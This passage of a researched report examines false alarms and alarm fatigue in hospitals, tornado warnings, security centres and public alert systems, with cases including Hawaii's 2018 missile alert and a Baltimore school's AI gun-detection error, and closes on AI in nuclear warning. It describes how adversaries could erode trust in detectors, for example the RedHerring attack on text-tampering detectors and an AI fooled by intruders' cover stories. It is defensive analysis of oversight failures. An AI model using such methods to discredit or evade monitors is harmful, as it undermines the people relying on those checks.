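| One reader of the summary | 40% | 0% |
| Two readers of the summary | 48% | 0% |
| One reader of the summary and one person who checks the original data | 88% | 80% |

Adding more readers of the summary could never raise the first figure above 50%. If the forger were careful, those readers would catch nothing, but the person with the original data would still catch 80%, unless the forger had also falsified that data.

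Extra approvals can even do harm, because a commander may mistake two signatures for two pieces of evidence. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1%) as for an AI (6.5%). If that holds for officers, an AI's false summary would be no less persuasive after a reviewer approved it without checking the data, and the approval would hide that it came from a machine. Readers of the intelligence report on the Chinese ship had the same problem.

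A useful second reviewer would examine the sensor readings or source documents and record a judgement before learning what the AI or the first reviewer had concluded. That takes longer than reading a summary. The crew that fired on the Tornado had one minute, so a second reviewer would have needed the data already on screen and the authority to hold fire while examining it.

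## Alarm fatigue and deliberate false alarms

Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms after exposure to many false or unimportant ones. An adversary can cause it deliberately by triggering repeated false alarms, then attack when people may respond slowly or not at all to a true alarm. This can work even if people recognize the false alarms as false, and it doesn't require tampering with the true alarm.

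### Three reasons to respond less

The term "alarm fatigue" covers at least three different effects. Overload occurs when alarms arrive faster than people can deal with them, so some go unanswered even if people believe every one. The cry-wolf effect is a loss of trust, in which people who have time to check an alarm don't bother because earlier ones were false. People may also respond less because they have correctly worked out that responding isn't worth it.

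That last calculation is simple. Suppose responding to an alarm costs C, and responding to a true alarm prevents an average loss of L. If q is the share of alarms that are true (one minus the false-alarm ratio), responding pays when

q × L > C

For years about three quarters of US tornado warnings were false alarms, so q, the probability that a warning is correct, was about 0.25. If an adversary tripled the number of false warnings, q would fall to 0.1. Someone whose cost of sheltering is 5% of the loss it prevents should still shelter. Someone whose cost is 15% should have sheltered before the increase but not after it. A purely rational person therefore keeps sheltering until q falls below C/L and then stops, rather than responding gradually less as false alarms accumulate. People can lose trust in warnings well before that point or long after it.

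The remedies also depend on why people ignore alarms. More staff or fewer alarms would relieve overload but would do little for someone who has stopped believing the system. Explaining what went wrong might restore trust, but it would not change the behaviour of someone who already understands the false-alarm ratio.

### Alarms at the hospital bedside

Most of the evidence on alarm fatigue comes from hospitals, where the false alarms are accidental. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2.56 million alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

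Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, had the lowest share of false alarms, at 32%. The share was 67% for a stopped heart and 97% for one type of slow rhythm.

One patient accounted for 5,725 of the judged alarms, or 45%. This patient's heartbeat signal was weak in six of the seven available ECG leads, and the monitor's software did not make full use of the seventh. But even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

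Many true alarms needed no action either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, the monitors raised about 3,500 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Of these, 168 were true. Only 12 of the true alarms were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 episodes were life-threatening.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms, not responses, so their figures measure staff exposure to alarms. They also cite a death reported in the press in 2010. The patient's low-heart-rate alarms sounded repeatedly before a cardiac arrest, and nobody on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

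### How quickly nurses respond

Christopher Bonafide and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia filmed the care of 100 children and timed 38 nurses' responses to alarms that sounded while the nurse was out of the room. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that 50 of 11,745 alarms, or about 1 in 235, required action. At two minutes per alarm, nurses would have spent nearly eight hours checking alarms for each one that required action.

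The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, but it varied a great deal with the situation.

| Situation | Median response | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 for other alarms |
| Nurse looking after one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 with more than two patients |
| Nurse with under a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 with more experience |
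| Patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 if they had not |
| No family in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 with family present |

Overload probably explains part of the difference between nurses with one patient and nurses with several. Most of the other rows seem to reflect sensible choices. Nurses responded faster to the alarms most likely to signal a fatal emergency and to patients who had recently been in trouble, and more slowly when a relative was there to call for help. The effect of experience is harder to interpret, because experienced nurses may have lost trust in the monitors or may be better at judging which alarms can wait.

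In the 2017 study, the number of unnecessary alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours made no difference to response time, which counts against the simplest idea of fatigue. But Bonafide's team had found such an effect in a 2015 study, so the question is open. The 2017 result also does not rule out distrust built up over years, which would affect a nurse on a quiet shift as much as on a noisy one.

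An adversary exploiting this behaviour would target the alarms that nurses still answer quickly. Researchers have attacked bedside monitors in a benchmark on archived recordings and created false alarms for stopped hearts, but the benchmark involved no nurses. Nobody has measured how many false lethal-rhythm alarms it would take before nurses answered them as slowly as other alarms.

### Removing unnecessary alarms

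The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) reports estimates that 72% to 99% of monitor alarms need no action. This suggests hospitals could safely remove most of them, and some have tried.

*Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (2024) describes how Yang, Su and colleagues reprogrammed the monitors in two units of a children's hospital to wait before sounding some alarms, so that brief dips in blood oxygen no longer set them off. According to a 2026 summary of the study by Philips, which makes patient monitors, the median number of alarms fell by 75% in one unit and 82% in the other, and the reduction was still 74% after two years. Cardiac emergencies, urgent transfers to intensive care and deaths did not increase. But the study was a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, and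 such emergencies are rare enough that a small increase could go unnoticed.

A randomised trial of a different kind of alarm, *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (2025), had a less clear result. Pu, Stephen and colleagues studied pressure pads that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up. They assigned 18 wards in Melbourne to use fewer of these alarms or none. Hospital managers and clinicians had agreed beforehand to accept up to 2 extra falls per 1,000 days of bed use in return for the time saved and better sleep.

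With fewer alarms, the best estimate was 0.22 extra falls, and the upper confidence limit was 2.00, just inside the margin. With no alarms, the estimate was 0.90 and the upper limit was 3.68, so the trial could not rule out an unacceptable increase. The wards also followed their instructions loosely. Those told to eliminate alarms had done so in only 29 of 45 monthly measurements, which would tend to make the groups look alike.

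Neither study measured how quickly staff answered the remaining alarms, although nurses in the children's hospital said they could respond better to the important ones. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026) compared 115 intensive care nurses, who were not randomly assigned, and found that those with a reminder tool handled alarms better and faster. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) say it is uncertain whether such gains last, and they found little direct evidence on how quieter units affect patient monitoring.

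Alarm reduction is a partial defence against a deliberate attacker. A nurse who hears 40 alarms a day instead of 190 is more likely to notice a sudden flood of false ones. But if a monitor ignores brief abnormalities, an attacker might prevent it from sounding in a real emergency by making the emergency look like a series of brief abnormalities. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) makes the general point that reducing total alarms is not enough if it delays the important signals.

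### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are closer to missile warnings than bedside alarms are, because most people receive only a few a year and ignoring a true one may be fatal. The evidence is mixed on whether false warnings make people less likely to respond.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. After adjusting for other factors that affect casualties, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

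Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and found that neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings issued there predicted whether the person took protective action. People thought their local warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the real one. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. Perhaps people who pay close attention to warnings both notice more false ones and act more often.

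Simmons and Sutter measured the outcome that matters, but not how people responded to warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also be more dangerous in ways that their adjustment missed. Lim and colleagues asked people about their behaviour, which people may not describe accurately. Still, their finding about perception is a problem for the cry-wolf explanation, because residents can hardly lose trust over a ratio they don't know.

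It also limits how far the reassuring result applies to an attack. A tornado warning that expires without a tornado is easy to forget, and there may have been a bad storm anyway. A warning that turns out to be a hacker's work would be in the news for days, as Hawaii's accidental missile alert was in 2018. People would then know about the false alarm, whereas most survey respondents did not know about theirs.

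### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

Human-factors researchers distinguish two kinds of behaviour that a warning system supports. Compliance is responding when the system sounds an alarm, and reliance is getting on with other work while it is silent. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and missed events to reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007). In their experiment, 32 students performed a tracking task while an automated aid watched for faults in a simulated system. An aid that missed faults seemed to reduce only reliance, as expected. An aid that gave false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and it harmed overall performance more than the aid that missed faults.

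If that holds outside the laboratory, an adversary gains more by causing false alarms than by causing a missed event that operators later discover. Operators who distrust the alarms will also stop assuming that all is well when no alarm sounds, and will start watching the raw data. This might be a good habit for a missile-warning officer, since direct sensor data showed that the warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false. In a centre where one person watches many screens, it takes attention away from everything else.

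### Security operations centres

Computer-security teams may have the problem most similar to alarm fatigue in hospitals. In Vectra AI's *2023 State of Threat Detection*, a survey of 2,000 analysts, respondents said their teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. They considered 83% of alerts to be false positives. These figures are the analysts' own estimates, and they predate the language models that now sort many alerts. Vectra also sells detection tools, so it benefits from alarming figures.

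Analysts often call an alert a false positive when it has correctly detected harmless activity. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners for *99% False Positives* (2022), and many described alerts that had detected what they were meant to detect, such as a large file transfer, but had a legitimate explanation. A better detector would not remove these alerts, because only someone who knows the organisation can tell that the transfer was a routine backup.

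An intruder can hide among such alerts if analysts have got used to closing them. The cover stories that fooled Gemini 4 in Canale's simulation worked the same way.

An intruder can also try to trigger false alerts. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) lists "gradually eroding trust" in a detector among the aims of an attacker on a car's internal network. Hossain and Moriano slightly altered messages in traffic recorded from a real car to try to fool five intrusion detectors. The detectors mostly resisted changes meant to cause false alarms, but all five missed many more attacks when the changes were meant to hide them.

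That resistance offers limited reassurance because a car's network carries so many messages. The recordings included 1.5 million harmless ones, so if an attacker could get even 1 in 1,000 of them flagged, the driver or the manufacturer would have 1,500 false alarms to explain. An earlier study that Hossain and Moriano cite reliably caused false alarms in several such detectors.

### Egypt's mobilisations in 1973

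The best-known case of false alarms before a real attack is the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel. Egypt had repeatedly called up reserves and held exercises near the Suez Canal that year. It did this deliberately, but without tampering with any sensors. The troops were really there, and the Israelis had to judge why.

Israel depended on reservists, so a full mobilisation took much of its workforce away from work. In the spring of 1973 the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, took the Egyptian preparations seriously and ordered a heightened alert known as Blue-White. Military intelligence, under Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely. The alert cost many millions of dollars, and no attack came.

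In the autumn Egypt massed troops again under cover of an exercise. Israeli military intelligence continued to rate war as improbable until the day before it began. Israel ordered full mobilisation only on the morning of 6 October, after a well-placed Egyptian source warned that the attack would come that day. The attack began at about two in the afternoon.

There are good reasons to doubt that this was a case of crying wolf, although people often tell it that way and President Anwar Sadat later described the earlier moves as part of a deception plan. Some historians think Sadat seriously considered attacking in the spring and put it off, in which case Elazar's alert was a response to a real danger. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, laid much of the blame on military intelligence's fixed belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike Israel's air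 bases. Officers already held that belief before the spring alert.

Uri Bar-Joseph, in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), mainly blames a few senior intelligence officers, above all Zeira. He argues that Zeira let his superiors believe that special listening devices in Egypt were working and had picked up no sign of war, although he had not activated them. If so, leaders were reassured by the lack of warnings from devices that were off, which is a failure of reliance rather than compliance.

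The spring alert probably still had an effect, but a less direct one than fatigue. It had made Zeira look right and Elazar look too anxious, so Zeira, who said there would be no war, had more credibility in October. An adversary who causes false alarms can strengthen the people in the other side's command who are inclined to dismiss them. Cost also mattered, because by the rule at the start of this section, Israel could afford to answer every Egyptian exercise with closer surveillance, but not with full mobilisation.

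### An attack on trust in a detector

*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) tested a small automated version of the same idea. The experiment used a classifier, which sorts text (for instance, by deciding whether a film review is positive), and a separate detector, which flags text that someone may have altered to fool the classifier. A human moderator looks at whatever the detector flags. RedHerring makes the detector flag text that the classifier still labels correctly, whereas an ordinary attack tries to make the classifier wrong. The moderator therefore sees a warning about an attack that appears to have done nothing.

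Rusert ran the attack against three detectors on four collections of news and film reviews. The detectors' average accuracy fell by 20 to 71 percentage points, depending on the detector and the collection. The classifiers became slightly more accurate, which made the detectors look even worse by comparison.

Three people then judged 120 texts, seeing each program's verdict. They agreed with the detector on 87% of the untouched texts, 67% of those altered by an ordinary attack and 41% of those altered by RedHerring. Rusert takes this as evidence of lost trust, but it is weak evidence because the judges assessed one text at a time. A test of trust would have to show them a run of false flags and then a correct one, to see whether they ignored it.

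The detector's flags on RedHerring texts were wrong only in the sense that the classifier had not been fooled. An adversary had altered every text, and the detector's job was to find altered text. A moderator who recorded the flags as "tampering, no effect" would learn that somebody was probing the system, while one who recorded them as errors would conclude, as the attacker wants, that the detector was broken.

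Rusert proposes dismissing a flag when the classifier is very confident, reasoning that real attacks usually lower its confidence. On the news texts, this raised one detector's accuracy against RedHerring from 34.9% to 82.6%, but it also raised the share of ordinary attacks missed from 3.2% to 11.1%. Retraining a detector on RedHerring texts helped much less, leaving it below 17% accuracy in every case.

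After a run of false alarms, any organisation faces the same trade-off as in Rusert's defence. It can make the system harder to set off, but more real events will then go undetected. According to the War on the Rocks article on surprise attack, this has happened in the US system for detecting nuclear explosions. The article attributes an "unhealthy emphasis on eliminating false alarms" to software that requires several sensors to agree, and reports that insiders call the result "the silent sensor syndrome". It blames the way the military buys the system, not an adversary. But an adversary who caused enough false alarms could push designers in the same direction, and the stricter rule would remain long after operators had forgotten the reason for it.

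RedHerring would be hard to use against a closed warning centre because it has to query both programs repeatedly and see their confidence scores. The programs in the experiment were also small, older models that handle short texts.

### Rare and grave warnings

Hospital staff and security analysts face alarms all day, while a missile-warning officer may go years without a serious one. Overload is therefore the effect least likely to carry over from those settings to the gravest warnings. In 1979 and 1980, the US command posts rarely held threat assessment conferences, but they held routine missile display conferences several times a day, and an adversary could try to overwhelm officers with events at that level.

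Lost trust could be a bigger problem with rare alarms than with common ones, since each makes up more of what a person knows about the system. A simple way to estimate the share of alarms that are true, for someone starting with no information, is

(true alarms seen + 1) / (all alarms seen + 2)

Under this formula, an officer who has never seen an alarm puts the chance that the next one is true at 50%, and three false alarms lower that estimate to 20%. For a nurse who has heard 1,000 alarms, 112 of them true, three more false ones lower it only from 11.3% to 11.2%. Real officers have information that the formula leaves out, above all that attacks are extremely rare. They also learn what caused each alarm, because a false missile warning leads to months of investigation, while a false bedside alarm usually leads to none. An officer who knows that a faulty chip has been replaced has less reason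 to doubt the next warning.

The War on the Rocks article, co-written by someone who had served in nuclear command and control, predicts that operators will be reluctant to declare an emergency if they have "been burned by false alarms unknowingly contrived by the enemy". No experiment has tested this on watch officers. In Kahn and colleagues' study, West Point cadets responded to a label about how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, which suggests that a system's reputation affects military users, but the cadets never went through a series of false alarms.

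The rational choice to respond less carries over best, because it depends only on how likely an alarm is to be true and the consequences of responding or not responding. It also helps identify which responses an adversary could discourage with repeated false alarms. Checking a second sensor takes very little effort compared with the harm of missing a nuclear attack, so officers should do it even if only 1 alarm in 1,000 is true. Dispersing bombers or calling up reserves is expensive and can alarm the other side, so commanders who have done it several times for nothing have good reason to hesitate. An adversary therefore gains less from repeated false alarms when a warning chain starts with easy, low-risk steps than when the first response is already expensive or risky.

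A forged alarm, unlike one caused by a failed chip, may also be evidence that an attack is coming, because somebody wants the warning system to be distrusted and may plan to exploit that distrust. Officers who learn that a false alarm was forged should therefore become more watchful, whereas fatigue would make them less so. They can learn this only if investigators find the cause in time and tell them, and NORAD never fully explained its alert of November 1979.

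## Sending, faking and cancelling public alerts

Staff who send a false public alert may learn within a minute that it was wrong, but the people who received it can go on believing it for much longer. Agencies have often prepared to stop an alert but not to tell people that it was false.

### How an official alert reaches the public

In the United States, thousands of federal, state, tribal and local bodies can send public alerts through a gateway run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA verifies each message and passes it on to mobile carriers and broadcasters. *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026), an order from the US communications regulator, the FCC, describes what happens next.

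Carriers transmit the alert from their cell towers to phones in the target area. Radio and television stations get alerts by two routes. One is an internet feed from the gateway. The stations' equipment uses FEMA's digital certificates to confirm where these messages came from, as TV Technology's *Digital Alert Systems Releases New Digital Certificate Bundle* explains. The other route is an older "daisy chain", in which each station monitors other stations for audio tones and repeats the alert. The tones encode the type of emergency, the area and the alert's expiry time, but they don't prove who sent them, so a station may pass on a forged alert.

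Once an alert has passed the gateway, neither system gives carriers or broadcasters the discretion to question whether it is true, according to *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), an FCC official's testimony to the Senate.

A false alert can reach the public through the genuine channel, as the ShakeAlert message of December 2025 did, or through a faked one. Checking the sender's identity helps only against a faked channel. An official who is mistaken, or who trusts an AI model that an attacker has manipulated, will pass that check, and so will an attacker who has stolen an official's login.

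### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency accidentally sent a false alert to phones, televisions and radios across the state. The alert warned of an incoming ballistic missile, told people to seek shelter immediately and added "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) said the same day that nobody had hacked its system.

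Maui Now's *FCC Report* (2018) reproduces the regulator's preliminary findings that the alert arose from a drill. The midnight supervisor wanted to test the day shift without notice during the handover, because that was a difficult time to respond. The day supervisor mistakenly thought the drill was for the departing shift and was not there to oversee it.

At 8:05 the midnight supervisor phoned the day shift, pretending to be US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but contrary to the agency's script, it also included the text of a real missile alert with the words "this is not a drill".

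Three warning officers heard the call on a speakerphone. The officer at the alert terminal later reported in writing hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and believing the attack was real. The others understood that it was a drill. The officer at the terminal chose the live alert from a menu that also listed tests, then clicked "yes" at a confirmation prompt. The prompt was the same for tests and live alerts, and did not show the message text again.

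The officer refused to be interviewed, so in January the investigators could not say whether the officer had believed the attack was real or had picked the wrong menu item during a drill. The FCC's final report in April accepted that the belief was genuine, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error and poor safeguards*. A clearer prompt could have stopped a mistaken click, but an officer who believed a missile was coming would have confirmed a live alert however clearly the software labelled it.

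A second person would probably have prevented either mistake, but Hawaii did not require one. McGinnis says requiring a second officer's approval would have stopped the alert, because the sender was the only one who thought the attack was real. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018) confirms that the agency introduced a two-person rule for both tests and real missile alerts within days.

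The rule offers less protection against a deliberate forgery. If an attacker imitated Pacific Command convincingly and left out the word "exercise", two officers listening to the same speakerphone would probably both approve the alert. Calling Pacific Command on a known number would expose the forgery. When the agency contacted the command at 8:10 that morning, the command already knew there had been no launch.

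### Thirty-eight minutes

The agency discovered its mistake at 8:08, when the sender's phone sounded the alert. The governor knew by 8:09. At 8:12 staff used the alert software to cancel the message, but the cancellation only signaled equipment further down the chain to stop repeating it. It did not send an all-clear or remove the alert from phones that had already displayed it.

For the next 15 minutes, staff contacted county agencies and broadcasters and posted corrections on social media. The first post appeared at 8:20. The governor shared it at 8:24, and later explained that he had not known his Twitter password. Staff did not meet to discuss sending a correction through the alert systems until 8:27. They wanted FEMA to confirm which category of message to use, and once they got through, everyone agreed within 45 seconds. Creating and sending the correction took another 14 minutes, and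 it went out at 8:45.

Asking FEMA for advice took little time. Most of the delay came from having no plan for correcting a false alert. The agency had a template for sending a missile alert but none for withdrawing one, so the false alert went out two minutes after the drill call, but correcting it took 38 minutes, longer than the roughly 20 minutes a missile from North Korea would have taken to land.

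Accounts differ on how much overloaded phone networks hindered officials during Hawaii's false missile alert. A state review found that key officials could not reach one another because wireless networks were saturated. The FCC did not find that congestion had kept Hawaii's emergency management agency from contacting other authorities or FEMA, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), a detailed summary of the final report. Calls from the public did overwhelm the agency's staff. Employees had access to services that give emergency workers priority on the phone network, but none reported using them. Anyone planning to correct a false alert should expect a flood of calls, because the alert causes it.

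The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented the false alert and the delay in correcting it. It recommended that agencies prepare procedures for false alerts and, according to McGinnis, that they issue corrections over the same systems as the original alert. Hawaii created a correction template and asked its supplier to separate tests from live alerts more clearly. According to FEMA's *Alerting Authorities*, the agency also requires authorities to practise sending alerts every month in a closed test environment.

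Another repair could make a future false alert spread further. Some Hawaii broadcasters had not relayed the missile alert because their equipment was not set to forward such messages automatically, and McGinnis reports that this was being fixed. The fix is sensible, since a real missile alert has to get through, but it makes the system depend even more on the people who send alerts.

### What people did with the warning

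In *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) asked Hawaii residents what they had done after receiving the alert. Most respondents did not take shelter straight away but first looked for confirmation in the news, on social media or in what others around them were doing, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. Disaster researchers call this search for confirmation "milling".

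Sixteen percent of respondents said they had seen and shared a tweet by Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress for Hawaii, stating that the alert was false. That share is probably too high for the whole population, because the researchers recruited volunteers through social media and email. People who were not online had to hear this from someone else or wait for the official correction.

Tweets from that morning show the same search for confirmation. Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, sorted 14,530 original tweets into themes. In the 38 minutes before the correction, many people asked whether the threat was real. Distrust emerged as a new theme in the 38 minutes after it, as people asked how they could believe the next alert. The study did not measure how common each theme was among residents.

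Corrections on social media did not reassure everyone. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine analysed 1.2 million tweets from 14,830 people in Hawaii (UC Irvine, 2019). Expressed anxiety rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the official all-clear, even though 35,000 users had passed on corrective tweets, and for some people it stayed high for at least two days. Some people did not know whether to believe the corrections, which was reasonable because only the alert had come through an official system.

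Milling gives the public some protection against a forged alert because people look for a second source. It also delays people's response when the alert is true. With a missile minutes away, people who spend five of those minutes looking for confirmation may have too little time left to find shelter. DeYoung recommends sending warnings over several channels at once, which would shorten the search. It would also make it harder for an attacker who controlled only one channel to convince people.

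It is less clear whether the alert made people less likely to respond to the next one. Some of DeYoung's respondents said they no longer trusted their local government to handle emergencies, and they expected to trust future tsunami warnings more than future missile warnings. Wider research on the cry-wolf effect is mixed, and none of these studies observed what people did when another alert arrived.

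### A cancelled alarm in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police officers with guns drawn handcuffed Taki Allen, a student who had been sitting with teammates outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Allen had been holding a bag of crisps when Omnilert, an AI system that searches the school district's camera images for guns, flagged him. This was an accident too, but here people had checked the AI's output and correctly rejected it before anyone called the police.

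The official timeline is in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police and a county councillor.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a safe-schools facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The school's principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
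| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

At least one person working with the police department therefore knew by 7:06 that the alert was false. The Baltimore Banner, reporting on an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education, wrote that 15 people received the original alert, ten of them in the police department. The timeline does not record anyone telling the precinct or the officers on their way that reviewers had cancelled the alert.

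The system did send the cancellation. Under the district's procedure, principals and other staff receive alerts and cancellations for their information, and only the safety office decides whether to call the police. The principal had opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone screen could miss the later text cancelling the alert. The principal tried to contact the safety staff, then talked to police, who had cleared the school grounds by the time the principal noticed the cancellation.

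The cancellation thus took two minutes to issue and at least 19 minutes to reach the person who acted on the alarm. Once the principal had passed the alarm on by word of mouth, there was no way for the cancellation to reach the people who received it that way. The officers received a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, not an Omnilert alert marked as cancelled. The report no longer showed that the claim came from a camera program or that trained staff had rejected it. The intelligence report on the Chinese ship had lost the record of its source in much the same way.

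Sending alarms to many people "for information" makes it more likely that someone will miss a cancellation. Suppose 12 people receive an alert they are not supposed to act on, and each has a 5% chance of missing the cancellation. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, compared with about 14% for three recipients. These numbers are illustrative, but they support the inspector general's recommendation that the district review how many people receive alerts.

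The inspector general also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and that the district hold training twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations, and it retrained administrators and police partners in November. The app is probably the most useful of these measures, if it marks the original image as cancelled. A principal who opened the image 11 minutes later would then see the reviewers' verdict without needing to notice a second message. The precinct could also have asked the safety office about the alert before sending officers, or while they were on their way.

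Accounts still differ on what the software mistook for a gun. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general wrote that the system had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, not to the bag. According to the Baltimore Sun (2025), Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed. That is fair, because the detector leaves the final decision to people. The district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required contacting the police, so safety depends almost entirely on the review and on people hearing the result.

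The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software considers moving objects and not a person's race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather rejects that conclusion. The inspector general's reasoning does not rule out bias, because software that is never given a person's race can still make more errors with darker skin. Comparing false-alarm rates across groups of students would test for this. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which examining the software could not answer.

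### Comparing the corrections

Hawaii's agency and Baltimore County's reviewers both recognised the false alarm within about two minutes. Their corrections then failed in different ways.

| | Hawaii, 2018 | Baltimore County, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff know the alarm is false | After 1 minute | After 1–2 minutes |
| First correction | After 13 minutes, on social media | After 1–2 minutes, within the alert system |
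| Correction over the alarm's own channel | After 38 minutes | After 1–2 minutes |
| Who was left uninformed | Anyone who had not seen or heard the unofficial corrections, until 8:45 | The principal, who overlooked the message, and apparently the officers |

Japan's weather agency did better in October 2026, when it cancelled a false magnitude-9.9 earthquake warning after about eight minutes. But the Baltimore case shows that speed alone is a poor measure. It is more useful to measure how long it takes until everyone who might act on the alarm knows it was false, which an agency can do only if recipients acknowledge the correction.

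Even a correction over the same channel may miss some of the people who saw the original, because a phone can lose its signal or leave the area before the correction arrives. Carriers also differ in how often they repeat alerts. In a 2021 test described in filings to the FCC, Verizon repeated an alert once, after a minute, while T-Mobile repeated it six times at five-minute intervals on its newer networks. The FCC now proposes that phones entering an alert area at any time before the emergency ends should receive the alert. More people would get true warnings, but a false alert would also keep reaching new people until somebody cancelled it.

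### Deliberate interference

Attackers have mostly targeted systems downstream of FEMA's gateway rather than the gateway itself. In February 2013, intruders got into the alert equipment of several US television stations and broadcast a warning that the dead were rising from their graves. Viewers could tell it was a hoax, but the intruders could have used the same access to send a believable message.

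Phones had a similar weakness. In a 2019 laboratory experiment, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder showed that ordinary phones would display a forged presidential alert from a fake cell tower, because they did not check where an alert came from. In October 2023, in the first days of the Israel-Hamas war, hackers exploited a flaw in a privately developed Israeli rocket-alert app and reportedly sent users false messages, including one about a nuclear bomb. The app was outside the official alert system, but people who relied on it had little reason to make that distinction.

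In November 2025 the FCC warned that intruders had taken over the equipment linking some radio stations' studios to their transmitters and had faked alerts by broadcasting alert tones. The same month, a ransomware attack disabled CodeRED, a commercial service that many US towns and counties used to call and text residents, leaving officials unable to send real alerts by their usual route.

A false alert is also harder to correct when it comes through a faked channel. An agency that sends a false alert itself knows which area received it and can use the same system to withdraw it. But the agency may not know who received a message from a fake tower, and phones still connected to that tower might miss the genuine correction. If the attack came through a private app, the correction depends on the app's developer.

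Regulators have fixed some of the weaknesses at broadcasters. In June 2026 the FCC (2026) began requiring them to use strong passwords, install security updates promptly and protect their alert equipment with a firewall or something comparable. It adopted these basic precautions 13 years after the television hoaxes. The FCC has only proposed requiring broadcasters to authenticate every alert before transmitting it, which would address the unverified tones in the daisy chain. The FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026) gives 29 September 2026 as the deadline for replies to comments on that proposal.

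In 2022 the FCC proposed that carriers take steps to ensure that phones display only valid alerts. The June 2026 order ended that proceeding. The three security measures it adopted apply to broadcasters and to cable and satellite services, and do not address forged alerts sent to phones from a fake tower.

Corrections need the same protection as alerts, because a forged all-clear can lead people to ignore a real alert. In Hawaii, the first official corrections came from social media accounts. If the missile had been real, an attacker who hijacked one of those accounts could have told people to leave their shelters. Requiring two people to approve a correction, and sending it through an authenticated channel, makes this harder but adds delay. The delay can be short if the agency has the text ready and two authorised people on duty; Hawaii had three warning officers in the room.

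## Whether AI belongs in nuclear attack warning, and which safeguards carry over

Missile-warning officers have only minutes to correct a mistake. A few safeguards helped them do so in 1979, 1980 and 1983, but those mistakes were accidents in systems that did not rely on machine learning. Militaries are now adding AI to the warning chain, and an adversary who wants to fake or hide an attack can study the safeguards in advance.

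### What is publicly known

Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, surveyed the three countries for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The United States had published the most about AI and nuclear weapons, with China a distant second. Even the US publications contain little about warning.

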